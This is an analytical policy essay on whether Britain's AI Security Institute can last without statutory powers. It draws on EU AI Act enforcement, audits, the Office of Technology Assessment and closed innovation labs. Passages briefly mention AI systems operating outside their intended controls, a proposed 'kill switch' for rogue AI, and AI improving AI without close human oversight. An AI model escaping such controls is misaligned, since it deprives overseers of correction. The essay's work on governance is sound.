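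That leaves developers with less to gain from a test. A face recognition company can advertise first place, but a model that comes first in a test of hacking skill may alarm customers and regulators. Developers still get some benefit from taking part, since an outside check may reassure customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned AISI's tests in documents they published with new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. But a company that expects a bad result has little reason to volunteer.

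NIST's record is therefore strong evidence that a government can keep measuring the ordinary performance of AI systems for decades, and AITE has a fair chance of lasting if enough developers join. The record is weaker evidence that a government can sustain the tests of dangerous abilities that AISI was set up to run. Government purchasing could supply part of the missing incentive. If agencies bought only models that CAISI had tested, developers would have a commercial reason to submit them, as face recognition companies do now. GSA's agreement with CAISI is a small step in that direction, but it covers systems that agencies are about to use, and the most worrying models may be ones no agency has yet considered buying.

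## The case for a statutory regulator or outside testers

Government purchasing can encourage developers to submit their models for testing, but only a law can require them to. The case for a law is that when a testing unit has no legal powers, companies can refuse to give it their models or ignore its findings, and a minister can close it or change its work without asking Parliament.

The first weakness is access to models. In 2024, within a year of AISI's founding, a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given it access before release, despite the agreement at the Bletchley Park summit, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* similarly argues that the American centre might lack the authority to do its job even with funding on AISI's scale.

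### What the Commons committee wants

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, made the case for legal powers in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Seven of its eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belong to Labour, the governing party. The committee had begun its inquiry five weeks earlier by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, as it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Four AI companies, AISI and senior officials gave evidence the same day.

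The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, which the table arranges by when they matter.

| Stage | What Britain lacks |
|---|---|
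| Setting the standard | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds |
| Development | Adequate controls on training, containment and use inside the company |
| Before release | Legal power to obtain models; independent verification of companies' safety claims; evidence of safety |
| Release | Power to restrict or halt deployment; adequate safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| After release | Mandatory incident reporting; adequate liability and redress |
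| Throughout | Adequate protection for whistleblowers |

The committee makes recommendations on all ten. The gaps in access, verification and power to halt deployment bear most directly on AISI, and closing only one of them would achieve little. Suppose a developer says that its chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons. A power of access would let government testers obtain the model without the developer's consent, and verification would establish whether the claim was true. If it was false, a power to halt deployment would let the government keep the model off the market until the developer fixed it, whereas at present the developer decides whether to release it.

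Without an agreed threshold, ministers would struggle to use a power to halt deployment. Most models give some help to some criminals, so someone has to decide how much help is too much. Otherwise each decision would be open to lobbying, and a company could fairly complain that it had no way of knowing the rules.

Testing before release may also come too late. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, and Byrne is particularly worried that some have begun using AI to improve AI without people closely involved. A law that applied only from public launch would not cover this internal use.

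### Why AISI might not be the right regulator

The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator and holds that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, should decide which risks society accepts. This is a good reason to keep the measurement of risks separate from those decisions. AISI's scientists can measure how much a chatbot helps a novice to grow a virus, but they were not elected to decide how much help is tolerable.

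Companies might also tell a regulator less than they tell AISI. A developer that shows AISI an embarrassing weakness today gets free help fixing it. If AISI could fine the developer or block its product, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve every conversation.

American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, which made them reluctant to report their mistakes to it. NASA, which can't punish them, collects the reports instead and removes the names before sharing the contents.

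Anonymous reporting would be harder in AI because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could often guess whose model a report described. Companies would become more guarded with AISI if they expected it to pass on its findings, but some were already guarded when AISI had no power over them. A law would guarantee a minimum of access, but it would probably make companies somewhat less candid.

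A separate regulator would also need people who understand frontier models, and it would recruit them from the same small pool as AISI. If it relied on AISI's staff instead, it would have little basis for disagreeing with them.

### The British government's position

In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer, that the government still preferred to regulate most AI where people use it. A medical regulator would deal with a diagnostic tool, for example, and a financial regulator with a lending model. By September Narayan (2026) was less definite, saying in a letter to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

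Breese (2026) writes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. After the October hearing, Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

Burnham moved closer to the committee's position on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that Burnham wants governments to agree on. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with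 Andy Burnham* (2026). Byrne replied that the principles echoed the committee's own.

But the announcement did not give Britain the power to compel anyone. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and will seek that agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government normally has two months to answer a select committee's report, so a formal reply would be due in January 2027.

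There is a reasonable argument for waiting for international rules. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could still set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but a company might respond by launching there late or not at all. International rules would make that less tempting. But negotiating them could take years, and AISI would have to rely on goodwill in the meantime.

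Some MPs want an emergency power sooner. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down data centres if an AI system threatened a catastrophe. This would close part of the gap the committee identified on halting deployment, but it would do little about a model running on computers abroad.

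### One regulator or several

Parliamentarians disagree about whether AI needs its own regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some of AI's harms but none coordinates the work, so some people who are harmed get no redress. The committee also objected that large developers can pass legal liability to the businesses that use their models, even when those businesses are poorly placed to spot the risks. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole supply chain.

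Lord Harper, a minister in the last Conservative government, opposes a single AI regulator. In a June 2026 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), he said existing regulators should apply common principles and balance them against their duties to support growth and innovation. These regulators already know their industries, and a new body would take years to learn as much about hospitals or banks.

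Sector regulators are better suited to overseeing uses of AI than the models themselves. A flaw that makes a model easy to manipulate can affect a hospital, a bank and a school, and three regulators would then have to investigate a problem that only the developer could fix. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that a single regulator for the underlying models could reduce the overall burden of regulation. Ritchie would start by enforcing companies' existing voluntary commitments, including testing before release.

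### The European Union's legal powers

The EU already has many of the powers that the Commons committee found missing in Britain. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models and sets stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

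The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. It can use its powers in steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the work.
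3. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation can itself lead to a fine.

The Commission could enforce these rules only from 2 August 2026, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how well the powers work, so the case for them still rests mainly on the text of the law.

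The Act also supports the objection that legislation is slow. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Enforcement began more than five years after the proposal. AISI, by contrast, published its findings on Mythos within a week.

Legislators can reduce this problem by putting duties and powers in the law and leaving technical details to documents that officials can revise. The EU partly did this in the AI Act. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act, and a separate code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it does not fully cover companies' internal use of AI.

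The Act protects the AI Office's powers better than the office itself. It defines the office as a function of the Commission, which could move the staff or merge them into another team, but whoever took over the work would still have the legal right to demand access to a model. If a British minister closed AISI, its successor would have to negotiate access again.

### Independent audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to enact a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires the audits from 2028.

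Unlike AISI's testers, an auditor usually checks records and interviews staff to see whether a company did what it promised. An auditor might find that a company skipped a safety test it had committed to, which AISI could easily miss. But a company can release several models between annual audits.

Audits help capacity last because they do not depend on one government team. If the law requires them every year, developers have to keep paying for the expertise even when ministers lose interest. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

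A large experiment in India shows how serious this can be. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

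An AI audit is harder to check than a chimney emissions reading, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. But the experiment suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters more than whether the auditor is legally classed as independent.

A company may also control what an outside evaluator can publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect legitimate secrets, but readers can't check whether they do.

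The United States may go further in relying on the industry. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, AI companies and the Trump administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. A similar body for AI could pay higher salaries than a government unit and would not need annual funding from Congress. But it would depend on fees from far fewer companies than FINRA does, so each company would have more influence over it.

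For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set the requirements for private testing firms, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Government departments could then hire certified firms, particularly to test AI in critical infrastructure. They say that widening AISI's remit in this way would need a deliberate political decision. The scheme would not replace AISI, since the government would still need its own experts to check the firms' work.

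### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, is a counterexample to the claim that a statute protects a public body. In the 1960s members of Congress had to vote on subjects such as supersonic airliners and missile defence while relying heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972 to get its own experts, and OTA began work in 1974.

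The Act made it hard for one party to control OTA. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its governing board and appointed its director. Most studies began with a request from a congressional committee. OTA's staff then assembled an advisory panel of outside experts and interested groups, but remained responsible for the conclusions. Their reports usually set out several options for Congress without recommending one. Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that this neutrality was partly a survival strategy, since OTA had to serve committees and members who disagreed.

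OTA produced about 750 reports and papers on subjects from acid rain to nuclear war, and some probably influenced legislation. In 1983, for example, OTA found little scientific evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them that way.

Despite this record, OTA closed in September 1995. Republicans had won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they began with Congress's own budget. OTA cost only about $22 million a year, but cutting it was an easy way to show they were serious. Critics also said that its studies took too long and that other bodies could do the work. Amo Houghton, a Republican member of OTA's board, won a House vote to keep some of its funding, but the final spending law paid only for closing it.

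Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so OTA still exists in law, but it has no staff, director or money. David Lewis thought that statutory agencies were protected partly because abolishing them takes an act of Congress. That did little to protect OTA, because Congress had to pass a spending law every year anyway and stopped funding the office.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over part of OTA's task. It began doing technology assessments in 2002, seven years after OTA had lost its staff, and created a larger science and technology team in 2019.

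OTA's closure is weaker evidence against a statutory AI regulator than it first appears. OTA only gave advice, so no company's legal duties went unenforced when it closed. The legislators it worked for also funded it, and no other group needed its reports. It still lasted 21 years, much longer than lab heads expected a typical innovation lab to last. One case can't show how much of that longevity was due to the statute and how much to the balanced board.

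In Britain, a statute can at least delay the closure of a public body, a protection that AISI lacks. The Audit Commission, a statutory body that oversaw the auditing of local councils in England, closed in March 2015, more than four years after a minister announced its abolition in August 2010. Parliament had to pass a law first, which gave the government time to arrange for others to take over the Commission's work.

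A law could protect a regulator's income as well as its existence. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority charges fees to the firms it regulates, so it does not depend on an annual grant from ministers. An AI regulator could do the same, but there are so few frontier developers that it could lose a large part of its budget if one left the British market.

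## Why innovation labs closed or survived

Few innovation labs had a statute or an income of their own to protect them. Some closed within months of an election, and others under governments that had funded them for years. For the closures below, officials cited no evaluation that had found poor results.

| Unit | Years | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindLab, Denmark | 2002–2018 | A digital task force replaced it | Change of priority |
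| Laboratorio para la Ciudad, Mexico City | 2013–2018 | A digital agency replaced it | New mayor |
| Innovation Centre, Colombia | Until 2018 | A digital government unit replaced it | New government as its contract ended |
| Service Innovation Lab, New Zealand | 2017–2020 | Other agencies took over much of its work | Funding tied to single agencies |
| Superpublic, San Francisco | 2016–2017 | It closed after a year | Loss of expected grants |
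| 18F, United States | 2014–2025 | The government dismissed its staff overnight | Spending cuts and hostility |
| NHS AI Lab, England | From 2019 | It moved to NHS England in 2022 | Merger of its host |
| New Urban Mechanics, Boston | Since 2010 | It outlasted the mayor who created it | Support from later mayors |
| Policy Lab, United Kingdom | Since 2014 | It outlasted several governments | Projects for many departments |
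| Behavioural Insights Team, United Kingdom | 2010–2014 | It became a company | Income from outside government |

### MindLab and the shift to digital government

MindLab belonged to three Danish ministries covering business, employment and education. It began by designing solutions to particular problems and later concentrated on teaching officials to experiment. In *What I learned at MindLab*, Prehn (2018) writes that on the morning of 1 May 2018 he was no longer its director, because political priorities had moved "from innovation to disruption".

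No election caused MindLab's closure. The lab had survived changes of ruling party in 2011 and 2015, and Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen had been back in office for almost three years when his Disruption Task Force replaced it. The task force's job was to reform the civil service with digital technology. Prehn told the journalist Jennifer Guay that the two units were "too similar" for both to survive, and that retraining MindLab's design consultants for digital work would have taken a few years. Ministers also get more credit for new units than for inherited ones, and Prehn added that the closure "was about being able, as a politician, to promote your politics".

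Seven of MindLab's 18 staff moved to a different job on the ten-person task force, which belonged only to the business ministry. Christian Bason, who led MindLab from 2007 to 2014, told Guay that many Danish municipalities now involve the public in designing services, whether or not they use MindLab's vocabulary. That may be MindLab's most important legacy, though it is hard to know how much of the change would have happened without the lab.

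There is no sign that MindLab closed because it performed poorly, but it also had little proof that it performed well. Prehn thought it was in its "best shape ever". Bason said that in Prehn's place he would have hired outsiders to measure the effects of projects, and spent longer on fewer of them. Prehn doubted that anyone could isolate those effects. Bason also pointed out that MindLab's founders had meant it to run for only a few years, so lasting 16 years was a good result.

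Accounts differ on why the well-known Helsinki Design Lab closed in 2013. In a foreword to *i-teams* (Puttick, Baeck and Colligan, 2014), Geoff Mulgan, then head of the British innovation foundation Nesta, says the lab could not find the patronage or resources it needed. *Stop Building Innovation Labs* says that Sitra, the Finnish public fund that ran the lab, decided design would be more useful spread across the whole organisation. Both could be true, since an organisation that plans to spread a lab's methods has less reason to keep paying for the lab.

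Some critics think the labs had grown stale. In *How to save your innovation lab*, Bernacki recalls visiting the lab of Canada's innovation department and noticing how little such places had changed since the 1990s, down to the sticky notes and funky furniture, though a lab's decor is poor evidence of its results. The Canadian lab closed within months of MindLab.

### New governments in Mexico City and Colombia

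Mexico City's Laboratorio para la Ciudad opened in 2013 under Mayor Miguel Ángel Mancera. Its staff of about 20 worked to bring new methods to a city government of 260,000, according to Apolitical, a news site for public servants. Its best-known project helped the city write a constitution with contributions from half a million residents.

Claudia Sheinbaum won the mayoral election in July 2018, and her officials began replacing existing teams. The lab's staff learned from the news that it would close in December. The new government planned a digital agency instead. One former employee thought this premature because, by their estimate, half the city's people had no internet access. Another staff member admitted that neither residents nor other officials had really understood what the lab did. The city did not answer Apolitical's questions, so this account does not include the new mayor's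 view.

Colombia's Innovation Centre also closed that December, when its five-year contract ran out. It had ten staff and belonged to the ministry for information technology, which ran it with the United Nations Development Programme. A new president, Iván Duque, had taken office in August. The staff had known the centre might close but had hoped for an extension. They learned 15 days before the contract ended that they would not get one.

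This is the clearest case of a lab closing despite good results. Technopolis, a consultancy that evaluates public policy, had independently assessed the centre and found that it was achieving its goal of strengthening public innovation in Colombia. That is better evidence than a lab head's opinion. But this was the centre's own goal, and a new minister could accept the assessment and still prefer to spend the money on digital services.

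Santiago García-Devis, who coordinated the centre, thought the trouble was partly that its remit was wider than the ministry's. The ministry was helping to pay for benefits that went largely to other parts of government. He also said that some traditional politicians saw innovation as a threat to the way they worked. He did not know whether any other agency would take over the centre's projects.

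In both places, a new government and a new enthusiasm for digital services arrived together, so these two cases can't show which mattered more. MindLab's closure suggests that a change of priority alone can close a lab. AI testing units now benefit from such a change because ministers are worried about AI. But digital services once helped make innovation labs fashionable, and by 2018 governments were replacing the labs with digital units.

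### Funding and mergers

New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab began in February 2017 as a five-month experiment in the Department of Internal Affairs, the only phase with a planned end. According to the lab's *How the Lab adapted and evolved its approach over three years*, the lab's governance group then approved further funding and a year's programme of work, built around events, such as having a child, that bring people into contact with several agencies at once.

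A new government took office in October 2017 with a plan for its first 100 days, and the agencies working with the lab prioritized it. The team also moved offices three times in a year, once after an earthquake. From 2018 the lab had a wider range of experts and a higher profile, but staff turnover rose and its future funding was uncertain.

The department announced in late 2019 that the lab would close by the following June. It explained that government funded agencies one at a time, which made it hard to pay for services that involved several, and that it wanted to look for a way to organise such services across the whole system. The election had weakened the lab, but the decision to close it came two years later. The department may have been making a budget problem sound better than it was. Still, it gave the staff more than six months to hand over their work, much of which went to the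 agencies responsible for each service. The department's digital branch planned to keep helping agencies without their own service designers.

ANZSOG's *Policy design labs and uncertainty* (2025), a summary of a later article by Jenny Lewis, explains why handing over documents is not enough. Someone has to carry a lab's lessons to other organisations, the people there have to agree to use them, and the lessons have to become part of normal procedure. New Zealand had willing recipients for the first two steps. The last step is harder to check, because an agency can inherit a project and quietly drop it a year later.

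Superpublic, in San Francisco, ran out of money. The city opened the 5,000-square-foot lab in July 2016 with the federal government, universities and local charities. It worked on transport and was counting on grants from the federal Department of Transportation. StateScoop's *Innovation labs take a gamble to improve city government* reports that the grants did not come after the change of administration in January 2017, and that the lab had closed by July. A former adviser said there had been plenty of goodwill but not much money. Because the lab depended on federal grants, a change of government in Washington could close it even if San Francisco's mayor still supported it.

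England's NHS AI Lab is closer in subject to the AI testing units, though it worked on AI for health care. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, announced it in August 2019 with £250 million, and it became part of NHSX, a new unit for digital health. Hancock resigned in 2021. The lab moved to NHS England when NHSX merged into it in 2022, and in March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England. A unit can lose its sponsor and its host without anybody deciding that its work is no longer worth doing. AISI was moved in a similar way when Burnham broke up DSIT, though it kept its name and its task.

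### 18F and the cost of a sudden closure

A group of White House fellows started 18F in March 2014, under President Obama, to help federal agencies build and buy better software. It was part of the General Services Administration (GSA) and charged agencies for its work. It survived Trump's first term but closed less than six weeks into his second.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported that about 85 employees received dismissal notices by email at 1:01 on a Saturday morning. GSA's leaders had asked offices to cut spending by half. The email called 18F "non-critical" and connected the decision to an instruction to end "non-essential consulting". But Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) recounts that about a month earlier Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump, had posted that 18F had been "deleted".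 That makes it hard to believe that officials assessed 18F's usefulness before deciding to close it.

Of the closed units, 18F had the most serious documented criticism. Inspectors found that in its early years it broke federal rules and cost GSA more than it earned in fees. In 2023 they found that it had misled agencies about the security of Login.gov, a service that lets people use one account for many government websites. These findings could have supported a case for closing 18F for poor performance, but the dismissal email didn't mention them.

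18F also had successes. By its tenth anniversary it had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies, and Federal News Network judged that it had won back some of its customers' trust. It had helped the tax service build Direct File, a free way to file returns online, which had just expanded from 12 states to 25. Willison (2025), in *18f.org*, quotes a statement in which the dismissed staff said that the Trump administration's own director of their division had called them "the gold standard" of civic technology.

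18F's staff could not pass on what they knew. GSA locked them out of their computers immediately, so they had "no chance to assist in an orderly transition", according to their statement in TechRadar's *US government cuts key software division without warning*. 18F's customers had to work out for themselves how to continue. New Zealand's lab, by contrast, had time to write a toolkit and find new teams for its projects.

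Some of the work lasted. Login.gov was already a permanent service within the same division, and the White House budget office has now told agencies across the government to adopt it. The tax service dropped Direct File before the 2026 filing season. The division's future is still unsettled. Will (2026), in *Some GSA tech workers may be reassigned, given option to leave agency*, reported in September that the division's acting director had given several employees two days to send in a résumé for "potential reassignment", with resignation or early retirement as alternatives.

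18F was closed even though it had money from other agencies and a staff more than four times the size of MindLab's. Researchers recommend both to labs that want to last. They help in an ordinary budget round, where somebody compares costs and benefits, but they do little to protect a lab from a leader who has already decided to close it.

### Units that survived

Mayor Thomas Menino created Boston's Office of New Urban Mechanics in 2010, and his successors kept it after he left office in 2014. It has tested self-driving cars and new zoning tools for housing. Philadelphia's innovation team also survived a change of mayor, in 2016, although Andrew Buss, the official in charge, told StateScoop that the transition was "quite challenging". He also said the true results of such work were hard to measure, so the team did not survive by proving its value with numbers.

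Britain's Policy Lab began in the Cabinet Office in 2014 and has worked for many departments, which gives it more potential defenders than a lab that serves only one. *Stop Building Innovation Labs* argues that, after more than ten years, there is very little evidence that methods like Policy Lab's have had much effect on high-level policy. If that is right, Policy Lab has survived despite little evidence of such an effect, whereas Colombia's Innovation Centre closed despite a favourable assessment.

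The Behavioural Insights Team survived by leaving the British government. In 2014 it became a company owned equally by the government, its employees and Nesta, and Nesta bought the other shares in 2021. Leaving let it sell its work to other governments and hire more freely, but the government now has to buy advice it used to produce itself.

Cherop asked the people running nine European labs how they kept going, and much of the answer was money from outside the host ministry. Latvia's lab had one employee for three years, until EU recovery funds let it hire four more in 2023. Lithuania's GovTech Lab used its first successes to win money from the state budget after three years, but it still finds out only at the end of each year whether it will be funded for the next. Four of its nine staff depend on the same EU recovery fund, which makes its last payments at the end of 2026.

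France's regional governments launched La 27e Région in 2008 as a three-year trial inside a digital foundation, on the understanding that it would close if it failed. It chose independence, becoming a separate non-profit association in 2012, and now has eight staff and a paying membership. It still depends on sponsors, but it now has many smaller ones instead of one, and members can stop paying in any year.

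An approved budget is not always enough. Nido, the Belgian federal lab, has sometimes had money it couldn't spend because the procurement or IT department saw the lab as a competitor and caused delays. Nido set up an advisory board of supporters from across the government and hopes to borrow staff from partner organisations.

GovLab Austria shows that a lab can survive in a much weaker form. A ministry and a university founded it in 2017. Its head tried to make it an autonomous organisation, but the leadership unexpectedly stopped the plan in 2021 and the head left. Since then, the ministry has lost interest, the budget has shrunk and the lab has been short of staff. Cherop correctly lists it as active, but it is no longer the lab its founders intended.

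Cherop used the interviews to build a six-step framework for keeping a lab open, which includes finding reliable funding and showing results. The advice is sensible, but the study included only active labs, so it can't show that the advice works. MindLab and Mexico City's lab both closed, even though MindLab had worldwide fame and the backing of three ministries, and Mexico City's lab could point to a new constitution. If closed labs followed the same strategies as surviving ones, those strategies can't explain why some labs survived.

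### How many labs survive?

The best starting point for a count is the 2014 *i-teams* report by Nesta and Bloomberg Philanthropies, for which Puttick and colleagues profiled 20 innovation teams and funds around the world. Fourteen of them had started since 2008. It is possible to say what became of about half:

- At least six were still running in 2025. They were Boston's office, La 27e Région, Finland's Sitra, the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, the Australian Centre for Social Innovation, and New York's Center for Economic Opportunity under a new name.
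- Two left government, the Behavioural Insights Team in 2014 and Malaysia's PEMANDU, which became a private consultancy in 2017.
- Congress replaced one, an American fund for new ideas in education, with a similar programme.
- MindLab closed.

The other ten are harder to trace, because cities and ministries often merge or rename such teams without announcing it.

The figure of one closure in ten probably understates how often labs close, because units that are easy to trace are more likely to be still operating. Some of the survivors also barely resemble labs. Sitra dates from 1967, has its own endowment and answers to the Finnish parliament, while Vinnova is a full government agency. Sitra continued after the design lab it ran had closed, which gives some support to the view that permanent institutions outlast the labs inside them.

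The result was worse in a larger sample of 113 labs that had each appeared in at least two publications. By September 2020, 27 of them (24%) had officially closed or could no longer be found online. Some of the 27 may still have been working without a website. The figure also can't be converted into a yearly risk of closure, because it doesn't account for how old each lab was.

### Why the known cases mislead

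Puttick and colleagues acknowledged that innovation teams often have short lives, and they deliberately chose ones that were active and showing results. Some of the 20 teams also had connections to the publishers. One was Nesta's own lab, two dated from Michael Bloomberg's time as mayor of New York, and a fourth, in New Orleans, used a model that Bloomberg's foundation paid for. The list is useful for learning how successful teams work but is a poor guide to how many fail.

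Any list of labs open on a given day also overrepresents long-lived labs. A lab that lasts ten years is ten times as likely to be open on that day as a lab that lasts one. Superpublic, which lasted a single year, would appear only on a list made during that year.

Stories about closures have the opposite bias. Reporters wrote about MindLab because people around the world admired it, whereas a three-person team that a county council drops after 18 months gets no article. The famous closures are therefore mostly of labs that somebody thought were good. Labs that closed because they achieved nothing are the least likely to have left a record, so poor performance looks less important than it probably is.

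The people who gave these accounts had also usually just lost their jobs. The governments of Mexico City and Colombia did not respond to Apolitical, and the head of the task force that replaced MindLab did not answer Guay's first request for an interview. García-Devis may be right that the ministry never understood his centre, but a finance official might have said that the ministry understood it and could not afford it.

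### What evidence would settle the question

To find out whether labs close because they are badly designed or because they have bad luck with politicians, researchers would have to start with labs that opened rather than labs that closed. They could list every lab founded in a few countries between, say, 2010 and 2015, including the obscure ones, and match each with an ordinary government team of similar size and age. Then they could compare how often the labs and the ordinary teams closed, both in the two years after a new minister or mayor arrived and at other times.

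If 30% of labs and 30% of ordinary teams closed in the two years after a new leader arrived, the lab closures would reflect normal political turnover, and changing the labs' design would help little. If 30% of labs but only 10% of ordinary teams closed, with no difference between them when leadership was stable, labs would be unusually exposed to politics, and a stronger legal basis or a wider set of sponsors might protect them. If labs also closed more often than ordinary teams when leadership was stable, the cause would be something else, such as short-term funding or weak results.

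American cities are a good place to test whether a team's survival depends on the mayor who set it up, because Bloomberg Philanthropies has paid for teams on much the same model in many of them. Researchers could compare cities where that mayor narrowly won re-election with cities where the mayor narrowly lost. The teams would be alike and the election result close to chance, so a large difference in survival would show the effect of losing the mayor who set them up.

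Such a study would have to record more than whether a unit was still open. GovLab Austria would count as a success on that measure and New Zealand's lab as a failure, although New Zealand may have kept more of the work going. Researchers would need to track each unit's staff, budget and tasks from year to year, including after a closure. They would also need the advice that officials gave ministers before each decision, because it is the source most likely to show whether poor results influenced that decision.

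## Money, legal basis and leadership of AI testing units

AISI has at least £60 million a year and its American counterpart has about $10 million. Both have far more than any of the innovation labs that Tonurist and colleagues studied. But 18F also had money and a sizeable staff when it closed, so the size of a testing unit's budget may matter less than who can take it away.

### AISI's budget

AISI's core funding comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. The Treasury gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) later published yearly amounts of £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, ending in March 2030.

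DSIT said this would "maintain current operations", but the plan cut AISI's budget by 9% and then froze it. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy about 6% less than the first. DSIT also called its figures a guide and kept the freedom to move money away from underperforming work. The same plan more than doubled the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million. AISI could plan further ahead than most innovation labs, but without expecting its budget to grow.

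In October 2026, four days before the Budget, Burnham's government promised AISI an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gave no time period for the funding. If the money were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it were all spent in one year, that year's budget would triple and then fall back to £60 million, perhaps leaving AISI with staff it could no longer afford.

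*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) also lists funding for several new bodies. A £40 million National Agentic Security Unit will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and a £70 million centre will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Another £100 million will go to a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats.

With this much new spending, ministers are unlikely to lose interest in AI security soon. But the new bodies could compete with AISI, as a newer unit did with MindLab. For now the division of work is clear enough, since AISI measures what AI agents can do and the agentic unit will respond when they misbehave. Both need people who understand agents, though, and a minister looking for savings might question the need for two such teams.

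### AISI's place in government

In 2025 AISI was a directorate, an ordinary division of DSIT that ministers could reorganise as they liked. When Kyle renamed it, he also restated its remit, saying that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the prime minister than its former parent, DSIT. AISI's minister also has more standing. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Burnham had given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. Both advantages depend on one prime minister's choices.

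The move has also separated AISI from some of its supporters in Parliament. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work, but it formally examines the spending of a different department.

### The promised British law

Labour promised "binding regulation" in its 2024 manifesto for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had not introduced such a law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to make some rules on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not yet used it.

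The government had also promised, in its reply to an earlier committee of MPs, to put AISI itself on a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, this was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Such a law might therefore have protected AISI's existence while leaving companies free to refuse it access. AISI still has no founding statute. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, restated the government's preference for leaving most AI to existing regulators.

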